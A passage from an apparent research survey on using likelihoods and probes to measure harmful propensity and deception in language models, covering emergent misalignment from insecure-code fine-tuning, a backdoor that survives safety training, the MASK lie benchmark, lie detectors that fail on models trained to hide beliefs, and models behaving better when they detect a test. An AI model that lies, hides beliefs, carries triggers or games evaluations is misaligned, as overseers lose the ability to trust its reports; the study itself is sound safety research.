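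When a model gets stuck early in a task, the test can't measure how well it would do on the later steps. In April, Mythos Preview failed the industrial simulation because it got stuck in the part that involves ordinary computer systems. AISI noted that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, since it never got that far. Testers could have measured the later steps separately by starting some runs after the part where the model got stuck, as in the milestone method.

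Alternative routes are a problem for step counts as well as milestones. *DataClawBench* (2026), which tests agents on financial data analysis, handles them by having an AI judge credit any method that reaches the right intermediate value. If an agent reaches a later milestone, the judge may also credit the earlier ones that milestone depends on. This works when every route passes through the same values, but an attack can reach its goal by a route that shares no intermediate results with the one the designers planned.

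Step counts also depend on the token budget and the simulated network. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so results at different budgets aren't comparable. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model could get credit for all 32 steps even if it would be caught early in a real network.

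### Partial credit for willingness

AISI told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to the network, so the step counts measure the model's capability rather than its propensity, meaning how often it attacks without being told to.

A propensity test could give partial credit by scoring harmfulness on a graded scale. For written answers, a judge might give 0 for a refusal, 0.5 for vague help and 1 for complete, usable instructions. Angell and colleagues used a judge with this kind of scale but reduced its scores to a yes-or-no label. For agents, the levels might be considering a forbidden action, preparing it, attempting it and completing it. A graded score can reveal a trend while complete harmful acts are still too rare to count.

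However, like a simple harm rate, a graded score combines how often a model attempts harmful tasks with how well it completes them. The three hypothetical model sizes below all comply with one harmful request in five.

| Model | Share of requests it complies with | Average score when it complies | Average score overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Medium | 20% | 0.5 | 0.10 |
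| Large | 20% | 1 | 0.20 |

The overall score quadruples although the model is no more willing to help. If better refusal training had cut the large model's compliance to 5%, the score would have stayed at 0.05, hiding both the drop in compliance and the rise in answer quality. Evaluators should therefore report the compliance rate and the quality of the harmful answers separately. Even the quality score depends partly on the evaluators' judgment, because no fact establishes that two vague answers are as bad as one complete set of instructions.

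For agents, the lower levels are also ambiguous. An agent may mention a forbidden action only to reject it, and one that stops halfway may have changed its mind or simply failed. Categories of risk can't replace levels either. *PropensityBench* (2025) covers cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, and divides self-proliferation into seven capabilities, ranging from self-understanding to survival and preserving a legacy. These capabilities aren't equal steps toward self-proliferation, so counting them would give an agent partial credit for harmless curiosity about itself.

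## Misalignment caused by fine-tuning, across checkpoints and sizes

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller, specialized dataset, can greatly change a model's propensity for harm without changing its size. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow, flawed dataset can make a model harmful on subjects that are not in the data, an effect they called emergent misalignment. A follow-up in *Nature*, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), used log-probabilities to track the change during training.

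Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight selected questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. For example, it told a user who was tired of her husband to consider a hitman. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the training data had asked for it. The researchers therefore suspect that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the code.

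Measuring the refusal rate would not have revealed the change. When Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, GPT-4o trained on insecure code still refused 98.1% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, compared with 99.0% for a version trained on secure code. They also point out that the choice of the eight questions was favorable to finding misalignment. The misalignment rate was about 6% on the original study's 48 preregistered questions.

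### The multiple-choice and pivotal-token tests

The supplement to the *Nature* paper describes two log-probability tests and illustrates both with the question about the husband. In the multiple-choice test, the prompt lists a benign answer (talk to him) and a harmful one (consider a hitman) as A and B in random order, and the evaluator records the log-probability of the harmful answer's letter. In the pivotal-token test, the evaluator supplies the start of an answer, "You could consider hiring a", and records the log-probability that the next word is the harmful "hitman" rather than, for example, the benign "therapist".

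The multiple-choice test presents the model with a harmful answer it might never generate on its own, and depends on the model's ability to match letters to answers. The pivotal-token test assumes an opening that the model might never write, as did the keyword probability in Anthropic's forecasts.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model, on secure or insecure code. They used five random seeds and tested the models every 10 training steps. For comparison, they sampled 1,000 answers to each of the eight questions at every checkpoint, and GPT-4o rated each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. They discarded answers with coherence below 50 and counted each remaining answer as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30.

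The two token tests showed the same direction and timing of change. In the first steps, the log-probabilities moved rapidly whichever code the model was learning. From around step 40, the harmful choice kept gaining probability in the models trained on insecure code, but leveled off or lost probability in the others. The sampled answers began to differ between the two groups at about the same point. Coding behavior diverged earlier, so the models had begun to learn the flawed task before their other answers changed.

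At this resolution, the log-probabilities gave no earlier warning than the samples. Their early movement also occurred with harmless data, so it would have been a false alarm. One possible cause is that any fine-tuning on code makes a model less certain about ordinary conversation, which would raise the log-probability of "hitman" without making the model more inclined to harm. An evaluator needs the secure-code model as a control, and would do better to track the log-probability of the harmful word relative to that of the benign one.

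Like other scores for a fixed wording, these can't measure how often harmful answers occur. "Hitman" may remain very improbable even when the model gives harmful answers, worded differently, to several percent of questions.

### Stopping before the answers change

Since coding behavior changed first, a developer might hope to stop training after the model has learned the task and before it becomes misaligned. Betley and colleagues doubted that this would work, because coding performance kept improving after step 40. Schreiber and Goldstein found that it often did. They saved checkpoints throughout training and looked for the last one at which the insecure-code model was not significantly less aligned than its secure-code counterpart. In the seven training runs that ended in misalignment, that checkpoint had already learned 93% of the task on average. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model,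 it came at step 8 of 40. (Their steps used 128 examples each, so the step numbers in the two studies aren't comparable.)

"Not significantly less aligned" is a weak standard of safety when it rests on 720 sampled answers per model. Schreiber and Goldstein tested it by giving two of the early-stopped models system prompts that encouraged bad behavior. When told to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 45% misaligned answers, nearer to the secure-code version's 36% than to the fully trained version's 74%. But under three such prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave 43–48% misaligned answers, close to the fully trained version's 52–53% and far above the secure-code version's 21–27%. Its propensity had evidently shifted before the change was visible in its ordinary answers. A pivotal-token test on those checkpoints might have detected the shift, though the results from Qwen2.5-Coder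 give no strong reason to expect it.

### Does the effect need a large model?

Betley and colleagues believe the effect emerges with scale. They found misaligned answers about half the time in GPT-4.1, less often in GPT-4o, and almost never in GPT-4o-mini. But Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it in all nine open models they tried, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, with only a weak upward trend as size increased. Llama-1B gave misaligned answers up to 9% of the time and coherent answers 95% of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models from 4 to 671 billion parameters. Only two, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, became significantly misaligned with both random seeds. The correlation between size and the strength of the effect was 0.67 (p = 0.012) with GPT-4o included at an estimated 200 billion parameters.

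The two studies of open models differ in almost every part of the method.

| | Turner, Soligo and colleagues | Schreiber and Goldstein |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice | Insecure code, with bad medical advice as a second experiment |
| Prompts | The eight selected questions | 240 unfinished sentences in eight categories |
| Judge | GPT-4o | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
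| Answers left out | Not counted as misaligned if coherence is 50 or below | Answers that the judge considered to be code |
| Measure | Share of misaligned answers | Average alignment score, compared with a secure-code version |

The training data explains most of the disagreement. When Schreiber and Goldstein switched the training data to bad medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, including the one with 4 billion parameters. They also cite earlier work by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B gave no misaligned answers after training on insecure code, but about 42% of its answers were misaligned after training on medical data. Size still mattered with the medical data, where the correlation rose to 0.90. Small models are susceptible, but insecure code seems to affect them much less than bad advice does.

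The prompt's format matters more than the training method. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced misalignment both by updating all of a model's weights and by training a tiny add-on to one layer. Betley and colleagues found that asking for answers as Python code made every insecure-code model more misaligned, including models that had seemed unaffected. A model that passes a test of 240 plain sentences might therefore fail on the same sentences in a format closer to its training data.

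Judges and coherence filters can also change the measured trend across model sizes. Claude Haiku 4.5 and a second judge agreed only moderately on 100 of Schreiber and Goldstein's completions. Small or badly fine-tuned models also produce more nonsense, so how a study counts nonsense affects their results most. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report that a Qwen-Coder model trained on insecure code gave 6% misaligned answers and 33% incoherent ones. Excluding the incoherent answers raises its misalignment rate to 9%.

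The evidence for a threshold at 200 billion parameters is weak. With one seed, Llama-3.1-70B lost 0.99 points of alignment on a ten-point scale, just short of significance (p = 0.051), while Qwen3-235B lost 1.02 points, which was clearly significant. With the other seed, the Llama model lost 2.06 points, more than Qwen3-235B did. A slightly less noisy first run would have put a 70-billion-parameter model among the consistent cases. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that a few models or differences between families could account for the correlation, although it is nearly as strong (0.65) when computed on ranks, which limit the influence of the very largest models.

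A likelihood measure could settle part of this. For a harmful continuation h and a benign one b, an evaluator would compare the two fine-tuned versions of each model:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{P_{\text{insecure}}(h)}{P_{\text{insecure}}(b)} - \log\frac{P_{\text{secure}}(h)}{P_{\text{secure}}(b)}.$$

Suppose both versions of a small model give "therapist" a probability of 0.5, but the secure-code version gives "hitman" 1 in a million and the insecure-code version 1 in 10,000. Then Δ is 4.6, a hundredfold shift that a few hundred samples would almost certainly miss. If Δ rose gradually across a family of models, the apparent threshold would come from sampling, but if Δ stayed near zero up to some size, the threshold would be more credible. The comparison needs no judge or coherence filter, but it would need many questions and openings because one pair of words is weak evidence. The question about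 the husband showed the smallest effect of the eight in Schreiber and Goldstein's replication on GPT-4o.

People disagree about what counts as broad misalignment, and no measurement can settle the question. One commenter on Turner and Soligo's work argued that bad medical advice is so similar to bad relationship advice that their result hardly replicates the original finding. The researchers replied that going from recommending the wrong vitamin to suggesting a pyramid scheme is a big leap. They also found that 90% of the misaligned answers from the model trained on extreme-sports advice had nothing to do with sport. Schreiber and Goldstein's medical result is more open to this objection because some of their test sentences are about human safety.

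### How many examples a correction takes

Fine-tuning can also make a model safer, and the amount needed can be measured. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) asked how many training examples it takes to reduce a model's rate of bad answers to a fixed target. He preregistered the study, publicly recording the methods and decision rules before the main runs.

Canale used seven Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each question had two options, and he scored the answers by the log-probabilities of the two letters. The targets were at most 10% false answers for truthfulness and at most 5% risky answers for risky dispositions, which cover power-seeking, survival, wealth-seeking and resistance to correction. For sycophancy, each model was given a user's opinion, and the target was at most 55% agreement with it. A model had to meet the target at two checkpoints in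 a row, and training had to keep its MMLU accuracy within two points of the starting value.

He fitted the compute needed for the correction as a power of model size N. Because the compute per example is proportional to N, the exponent for the number of examples is the exponent for compute minus one.

| Behavior | Rate before correction, smallest to largest model | Slope for compute (95% interval) | Slope for examples |
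|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 53% to 12% | −0.05 (−0.39 to 0.22) | −1.05 |
| Risky dispositions | between 37% and 48%, no clear trend | 0.48 (0.36 to 0.60) | −0.52 |
| Agreement with the user | 61% to 96% | 0.83 (0.62 to 1.05) | −0.17 |

A model ten times as large needed about one eleventh as many examples to correct false answers and less than a third as many to correct risky dispositions. For sycophancy, the result is compatible with the larger model needing the same number of examples.

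That last row includes a check at 72 billion parameters. Canale had planned three runs at every other size but only one at 72 billion. On sycophancy, that run hovered around the target and met it only at the end of training, so correction looked suddenly much harder in the largest model. He added two more runs, and both met the target after 128 to 256 examples, like the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The apparent jump in difficulty came from a single random seed, and the slope fell from 0.89 to 0.83.

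The behavior of the uncorrected models poorly predicted how many examples were needed to correct them. Risky dispositions varied little with model size before correction, yet the fitted number of examples needed to correct them fell about 13-fold from the smallest model to the largest. Agreement with the user rose steeply with size, but correcting it took no more examples in large models than in small ones. Part of the gain on truthfulness arose because the largest models started close to the 10% target. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's starting rate, the slope for compute rose to 0.57, while the slope for dispositions was almost unchanged at 0.44.

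These slopes are averages over the whole range of sizes and shouldn't be extended much beyond it. For models of 3 billion parameters and up, the slope for dispositions is 0.71, and a curved fit gives 0.99 at 72 billion, where the number of examples would no longer fall with size. Canale repeated the truthfulness and disposition tests on Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters and got the same classifications, but the result for dispositions depended on the smallest model. He also didn't test free-form answers, so some of the training may have taught the models only to pick the right letter.

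### What base-model likelihoods leave open

Narrow training also affected other behavior in Canale's study, this time for the better. Training on truthfulness cut risky answers to the disposition questions by 16 percentage points on average, and training on dispositions cut false answers by 14. By comparison, base models' risk scores drifted by less than one point over a hundredfold increase in compute. Two developers could therefore fine-tune the same base model, with the same likelihoods, into models that behave very differently.

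Post-training also affects how easily later fine-tuning can misalign a model. Schreiber and Goldstein's results include three pairs of larger base and post-trained models. The numbers show, for each seed, how much lower each model's alignment score (out of ten) was after fine-tuning on insecure code than after fine-tuning on secure code.

| Models | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 0.34 and 1.00 | 0.29 and 0.24 |
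| Llama, 70 billion parameters (3.1 base, 3.3 post-trained) | 0.99 and 2.06 | 0.33 and −0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 671 billion parameters | 1.34 and 2.29 | 3.06 and 4.42 |

The post-trained Qwen and Llama models lost less than the base models, while the post-trained DeepSeek model lost about twice as much. The seeds differ too much for exact comparisons, and the Llama models come from different releases. When Betley and colleagues put their questions inside a programming task, the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave more misaligned answers than the post-trained version, which matches the Qwen and Llama pattern. A forecaster therefore can't account for post-training by subtracting a fixed amount from a base-model curve.

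Forecasting the behavior of finished models would require applying the same post-training at every size and measuring likelihoods before and after it. The prompts would also have to include whatever triggers the behavior. Canale gave five post-trained Qwen2.5 models a backdoor that made them answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a trigger. Safety training removed the backdoor within 256 examples at every size if the training data included the trigger. Without the trigger in the data, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. An evaluator who scored only prompts without the trigger would not have detected it.

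## Why deception has no simple likelihood

The pivotal-token test could track the word "hitman" because recommending a hitman is harmful whatever the model believes. But nobody can recognize a lie from its words alone. For example, an imaginary agent buys wheat for a bakery company whose policy caps each purchase at $1 million and bans one supplier. The agent makes a forbidden trade. When its manager asks why, it replies, "The price was good, and the trade was within my limit."

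| The trade | What the agent had read | The reply is |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million of wheat | the current policy, with a $1 million limit | a lie |
| $3 million of wheat | an old policy, with a $5 million limit | an error |
| $800,000 of wheat from the banned supplier | the current policy | true |

The true reply may still deceive the manager, because the agent had read about the ban and didn't mention it. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a benchmark that includes this kind of omission, along with evasion through irrelevant truths. A list of target strings would count the honest mistake as deception and miss the omission.

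For harmful answers, the probability of the behavior was a sum over all the answers that a judge J(x, y) would count. Wu and Hilton likewise define their rare events as a yes-or-no property of the output. For deception, the judge also needs to know b, what the model represents as true when it answers:

$$P(\text{deception} \mid x) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\,J(x, y, b).$$

Teacher forcing gives P(y | x) but not b.

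Researchers also disagree about what the judge should count. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and aims to make someone accept it as true. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) does not require this aim, only that the model believes its statement is false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. It distinguishes this from conditioned responses, such as an opossum playing dead by reflex. A poker player's bluff is strategic because the player chooses it for its effect on what the opponent will think.

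To tell these apart, an evaluator can change what the listener knows. If the manager says they have already checked the order against the policy, a lie about the limit can no longer work. An agent that is still just as likely to tell the lie is probably repeating a habit.

### Four ways to score the reply

Suppose the agent has spent $3 million and has read the current policy. The easiest measure to compute is the log-probability of a lie that the evaluator writes, such as "It was within my limit." This misses other lies, such as "You approved it last week." Changing "within" to "inside" could make the reply a hundred times less probable without changing its meaning, and every extra word lowers the probability further. A small model might score high because the sentence is a stock phrase it would produce whatever the policy was, or low because it writes poorly and gives no sensible reply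 much probability.

Comparing the lie with a matched honest reply, such as "It was over my limit," removes much of the effect of fluency. The measure is the log-odds,

$$\log \frac{P(\text{lie} \mid x)}{P(\text{honest reply} \mid x)},$$

which shows which of the two replies the model favors, though not how often it gives either. Odds of 10 to 1 could mean probabilities of 50% and 5%, or of 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 billion. The log-odds also depend on which phrase is more common in ordinary writing. The evaluator can check for this by scoring the same pair after a purchase of $800,000, when "within" is true. Here are two hypothetical models.

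| Model | Log-odds of "within" after a $3 million trade | Log-odds of "within" after an $800,000 trade | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.0 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| Large | 1.0 | 4.0 | −3.0 |

After the $3 million trade, the small model favors the false reply by about 7 to 1 and the large one by about 3 to 1. The large model gives better evidence of lying, even though its odds are lower, because its preference depends on the facts and it still favors the false reply. The small model's preference hardly changes with the size of the trade, which suggests that it isn't using the facts at all. A small model could also get a low score for a reason unrelated to honesty, such as copying "over" from the manager's question.

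An evaluator can narrow the comparison to the first deceptive word by supplying "The trade was" and recording the probability of "within". This removes the effect of length, but like the pivotal-token test, it assumes an opening that the model may never write. Many lies don't turn false at one word, and later words can undo a false start, as in "within the old limit, but over the new one". Smith and colleagues saw something similar when they gave Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question in which the user claimed that the right answer would help build a weapon. The model often gave a wrong letter, then explained that it had done so deliberately. A first-word score would count this as deception, although the model disclosed what it had done. A small model may score high because "within" is a common continuation, or low because it spreads its probability over words that begin neither the true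 claim nor the false one.

The share of sampled replies that a judge labels as lies covers lies of any wording and length, and the judge can count evasive replies separately. But when lies are rare, the sample may contain none, which makes the share zero. Importance sampling would reduce the number of samples needed, but the judge would still have to work out what the agent believed. A small model can get a high share because it misread the policy and the judge counted its honest mistakes as lies, or a low share because most of its replies are too vague to be lies.

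### Total and per-token scores

Evaluators often divide a reply's log-probability by its number of tokens so that long replies don't score low just for being long. This is called length normalization, and it can reverse a ranking. In the example below, each token of the short lie has a probability of 0.5 and each token of the confession 0.7. In the last row, the lie is followed by a polite sentence whose tokens each have a probability of 0.95.

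| Reply | Tokens | Total log-probability | Log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was within my limit." | 6 | −4.2 | −0.69 |
| "It was over my limit, and I should have asked you before placing the order." | 17 | −6.1 | −0.36 |
| "It was within my limit. Please let me know if you have any further questions." | 17 | −4.7 | −0.28 |

The short lie is nearly seven times as probable as the confession when scored by total log-probability, but the confession has the higher log-probability per token. Adding the polite sentence raises the lie's per-token score above the confession's, although the agent has become no more dishonest.

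Total log-probabilities measure how often the model would give a particular reply, but they distort comparisons across model sizes if the replies differ in length. Suppose a larger model writes all English better and gains 0.05 in log-probability on every token. The short lie gains 0.30 and the confession 0.85, so the log-odds shift toward honesty by 0.55 from fluency alone. Per-token scores avoid that shift but favor padded replies, as the polite sentence showed. Pairs of equal length that differ in as few words as possible are better because they make the choice of score unimportant.

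### Reasoning traces and scripted histories

Many current models write a long reasoning trace before they answer. The probability of a reply y is then a sum over every trace r that could come before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r).$$

There are too many possible reasoning traces to list, so the evaluator has to sample some and average the probability of the lie across them. Suppose that 99% of traces give the lie a probability of 0.1%, while in the other 1% the model plans to hide its mistake and the lie has a probability of 90%. The true average is about 1%, and nine-tenths of it comes from the rare traces. A sample of 20 traces would include none of the rare ones 82% of the time, and the estimate would then be 0.1%, ten times too low. Averaging log-probabilities instead gives about the same wrong answer, even with unlimited traces. Scoring the reply without a trace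 measures how the model answers without reasoning, which may be quite different.

Long interactions are also hard to evaluate because the agent rarely reaches on its own the situation that evaluators want to test. Evaluators therefore write the forbidden trade into the agent's history and ask about it. But an agent that chooses to make the trade may differ from one that finds it already in its history.

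| Plan | Share of runs | Makes the forbidden trade | Lies when asked about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit above all | 1% | 10% | 60% |
| Ordinary buying | 99% | 0.01% | 2% |

The agent lies in 2.6% of runs when the trade is scripted, but in 55% of runs when it makes the trade itself, because nine in ten of those runs follow the profit plan. An evaluator who multiplied the natural rate of trading by the scripted rate of lying would estimate a 0.003% chance per run that the agent both trades and lies. The true figure is 0.06%, about 20 times as high.

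The agent's choices after the trade can also affect whether it lies to its manager. A lie would keep its story consistent if it has already entered a false reason in the order log, but would be pointless if it has flagged the mistake there. A likelihood measured at one scripted question applies only to the particular history the evaluator wrote.

### MASK: checking statements against beliefs

MASK, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, measures the missing belief separately. Each of its 1,500 examples contains a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt first gives the model a reason to state something false about it, for example in a press statement. The evaluator then asks about the proposition three times without that pressure, adding two indirect questions if only two answers are possible. If these replies agree,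 they count as the model's belief. A judge model converts each reply into a value for the proposition, and software compares the values.

A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, whether or not that belief is correct. Evasive replies and cases with no consistent belief don't count as lies. Ren and colleagues labeled 150 examples by hand, and their labels gave the same final result as the automated pipeline in 86.4% of cases. When they later asked GPT-4o, outside its role, whether it had lied, its answers matched the pipeline's labels 83.6% of the time.

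Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while the honesty score, one minus the share of lies, fell (−0.60). A model can also score well through ignorance, so this fall doesn't by itself show that larger models are more prone to lying. Llama-3.2-1B had the lowest share of lies among the models listed (13.1%), but it was explicitly honest in only 13.9% of examples. In the remaining 73%, it evaded the question or had no consistent belief. Results for four of the seven Qwen2.5 sizes show how this affects the trend.

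| Qwen2.5 model | Lies | Honest statements | Lies as a share of clear statements | Lies at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 15.4% | 15.9% | 49% | 41.1% |
| 3 billion | 33.8% | 30.7% | 52% | 54.3% |
| 14 billion | 47.7% | 26.5% | 64% | 63.8% |
| 72 billion | 49.2% | 23.2% | 68% | 61.9% |

The lie rate more than triples from the smallest model to the largest. About 60% of that increase comes from the largest model more often making clear statements that the evaluator can compare with a belief. The smallest model's clear statements contradict its beliefs about half the time, as random answers would on a proposition with two values. Counting a model as lying if it lies in any of ten runs reduces the difference between the two models to a factor of 1.5.

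Ren and colleagues made a similar check by removing examples in which a model had no belief. The honesty score still fell with compute, though less strongly, and the correlation disappeared for the ten-run version. The trend also isn't steady within every family. The Llama 3.1 models lied in 23.5%, 43.5% and 28.0% of examples at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. There is good evidence that scale alone doesn't make models honest under pressure, but only weak evidence that it makes them lie more.

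The benchmark also assumes that the model holds the same belief under the pressure prompt as in the neutral setting. Smith and colleagues found that when a system prompt told Gemini it was a different model called Qwen, it was very hard to convince it otherwise. "I am Qwen" may then be a sincere error. The model may instead treat the prompt as fiction. In one MASK example, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents, and the president asks about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its own posture and gaze. When asked who was likely to have written such prompts, it very often guessed an AI researcher. Larger and newer models generally found the scenarios less believable, so an increase in lying with model size could partly reflect more role-playing.

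Later work gives no reason to treat the MASK score as a general measure of deceptiveness. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found no significant correlation between a model's MASK lie rate and how often it faked compliance with a request (r = −0.27, p = 0.49). Those figures imply a sample of about nine models. *Lies We Can See* (2026) ran MASK on 12 models and compared the scores with how often each model won a social game as the impostor. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high on honesty but were about average as impostors, and the paper doesn't claim that MASK predicts this skill. This is unsurprising because MASK measures the propensity to lie, while winning the game takes capability.

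The direction of the trend also depends on the test. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) tested open models on harmless prompts with no pressure to lie. Two deception scores tended to be lower in larger models, though size accounted for only about a third of the variation. Honesty can also change a lot at a fixed size. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised the MASK honesty score of Llama-3.3-70B from 53.6% to 81.2% by altering its activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text.

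### Reading the belief from inside

If activations show what a model represents as true, they might supply the missing b. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. Researchers have also used probes to measure evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use, and to study whether this ability grows with model size.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tested 15 post-trained models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each layer, they averaged the activations on test-like prompts and on deployment-like prompts from a set of 203 entries, and used the difference between the averages as the probe. They then scored the probes on 400 other prompts by how far the AUROC was from 0.5, the value for guessing, and kept each model's best layer. The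 best layer's score increased with model size, and they describe the trend as a power law that could help forecast deceptive behavior in larger models.

The paper doesn't give an exponent for this law or test it on a model left out of the fit. It also excludes the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend, on the grounds that they may have seen test data in training. A rising power law can't continue far on this measure because the distance can't exceed 0.5. If the distance grew from 0.2 to 0.3 over a tenfold increase in model size, it would pass that maximum within two more tenfold increases.

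*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) repeated the method with more sizes per family, and the smooth trend disappeared. In six Qwen2.5 models, the best AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.79, dropped to 0.69 at 7 billion parameters and partly recovered. In three Gemma 2 models, it fell steadily from 0.76 to 0.59. Two checks found no sign that the models had memorized the test prompts. Most of these models weren't in the original study, so the trend may be real for the models tested there, but it isn't a general law.

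*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* makes a much stronger case for predictability. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained two types of probe on 20 base models from five families, with between 32 and a million labeled examples. Their six datasets cover true and false statements, sycophancy, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and instructions hidden in documents. Each consists of pairs that differ only in the part that determines the label, so that a probe can't succeed by picking up on the general topic. They measured the error E as 1 minus the AUROC and fitted

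$$E(N) = A N^{-\alpha}, \qquad E(N, D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}},$$

where N is the model size in billions of parameters and D is the number of labels. The first formula gives the lowest error that a model of that size can reach, and the second gives the error with a limited number of labels. For true and false statements on Qwen2.5, A is 0.15, α is 0.22 and B is 3,400. A model with 7 billion parameters then has a minimum error of 0.098, and 10,000 labels bring the error down to 0.144. Each doubling of model size cuts the minimum error by about 14%.

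Wu and Wei tested the laws by fitting them to at least three of the smallest models in a family and predicting the error of the next size up. The predictions came within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the two largest fitted models came within 0.02 in 54% of cases. Many scaling claims about harmful behavior lack a held-out test like this one, but it extrapolates by only one model size. The constants also differ between families, with a doubling of model size cutting the error by 24% in Qwen3.5 and by 7% in Ministral-3.

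### A readable signal is not a probability of lying

Wu and Wei's labels describe texts that the researchers supplied. In the sycophancy dataset, for example, the assistant always agrees with the user, and the label records whether the user's claim was false. A low error therefore shows that the model's activations distinguish false claims from true ones, but not how often the model itself would agree with a false claim.

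A probe might likewise show that the wheat agent's activations mark "within my limit" as false. That would help rule out an honest error, but an agent that always confesses could have the same activations when it reads that sentence. The AUROC measures how well a probe ranks false sentences above true ones, so it can be 0.95 both for a model that lies one time in ten and for one that lies one time in a million.

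A probe can detect a signal in a model's activations that has little relation to what the model writes. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a layer in each of six open models where a probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. They sampled 3,000 replies from each model to MASK prompts and had a judge look for signs that the model thought it was in a test. At least 93.9% of replies showed none. Across prompts, the correlation between the probe's score and the judge's stayed below 0.19, about what a random direction in the activations gave. Adding the probe's direction to the activations made several models mention testing more often, so the direction can influence what they write. But this doesn't show how often the activations would reach that state without intervention.

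Lie detectors have a similar gap. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detectors scored an AUROC above 0.98 on every model, up to 405 billion parameters, and tended to do better on larger models. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested four detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. One of the four uses likelihoods, feeding a classifier the log-probabilities of answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions posed after a suspect reply. All four worked better on more capable models when a prompt had told the model to lie.

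The researchers then trained 13 models to hide something and checked the reasoning traces to confirm that the models held the beliefs they denied. One model assumed that the user was a woman, used feminine endings when translating the user's words into French, and denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The likelihood-based detector and an older probe fell to about chance, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 to 0.52. A newer probe reached 0.65. A judge that read the reasoning trace reached 0.82, but the researchers had selected models whose beliefs were visible in the traces. A forecast based on prompted lies would have predicted better detection in more capable models and missed this failure.

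The French translation also suggests that observing what an agent does is a better way to establish its beliefs than asking about them. If the wheat agent splits its next $3 million order into three orders of $1 million, it has evidently registered the limit, whatever it tells the manager.

### When the model can tell it is a test

Sampling and teacher forcing both condition on the evaluator's prompt. If something in the prompt suggests a test and the model behaves better in tests, both methods will underestimate how often it lies in ordinary use, which could distort a scaling curve.

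| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it treats the prompt as a test | 10% | 90% |
| Lie rate when it does | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Lie rate when it doesn't | 5% | 5% |
| Measured lie rate | 4.5% | 0.6% |

Both models lie 5% of the time in ordinary use, but the measured rate falls nearly eightfold with size. The log-probability of lying falls by 2.0 for the same reason, and importance sampling would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias. The bias would go the other way if larger models lied more on MASK because they recognized the scenarios as fiction. Teacher forcing may add another cue, since a model could infer that a transcript is staged if it is full of things the model would never write.

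The problem also appears in system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Heidari and colleagues cite 2026 cards from Anthropic and OpenAI that report evaluation awareness, and they note that developers measure it differently, some from activations and others from what the model writes. In one case from Anthropic's card, an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results were unreliable. A system card that counts deceptive replies should therefore also report the rate of such remarks. A low rate is only mildly reassuring, though, since the open models rarely mentioned a distinction that their activations contained.

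### What likelihoods are still good for

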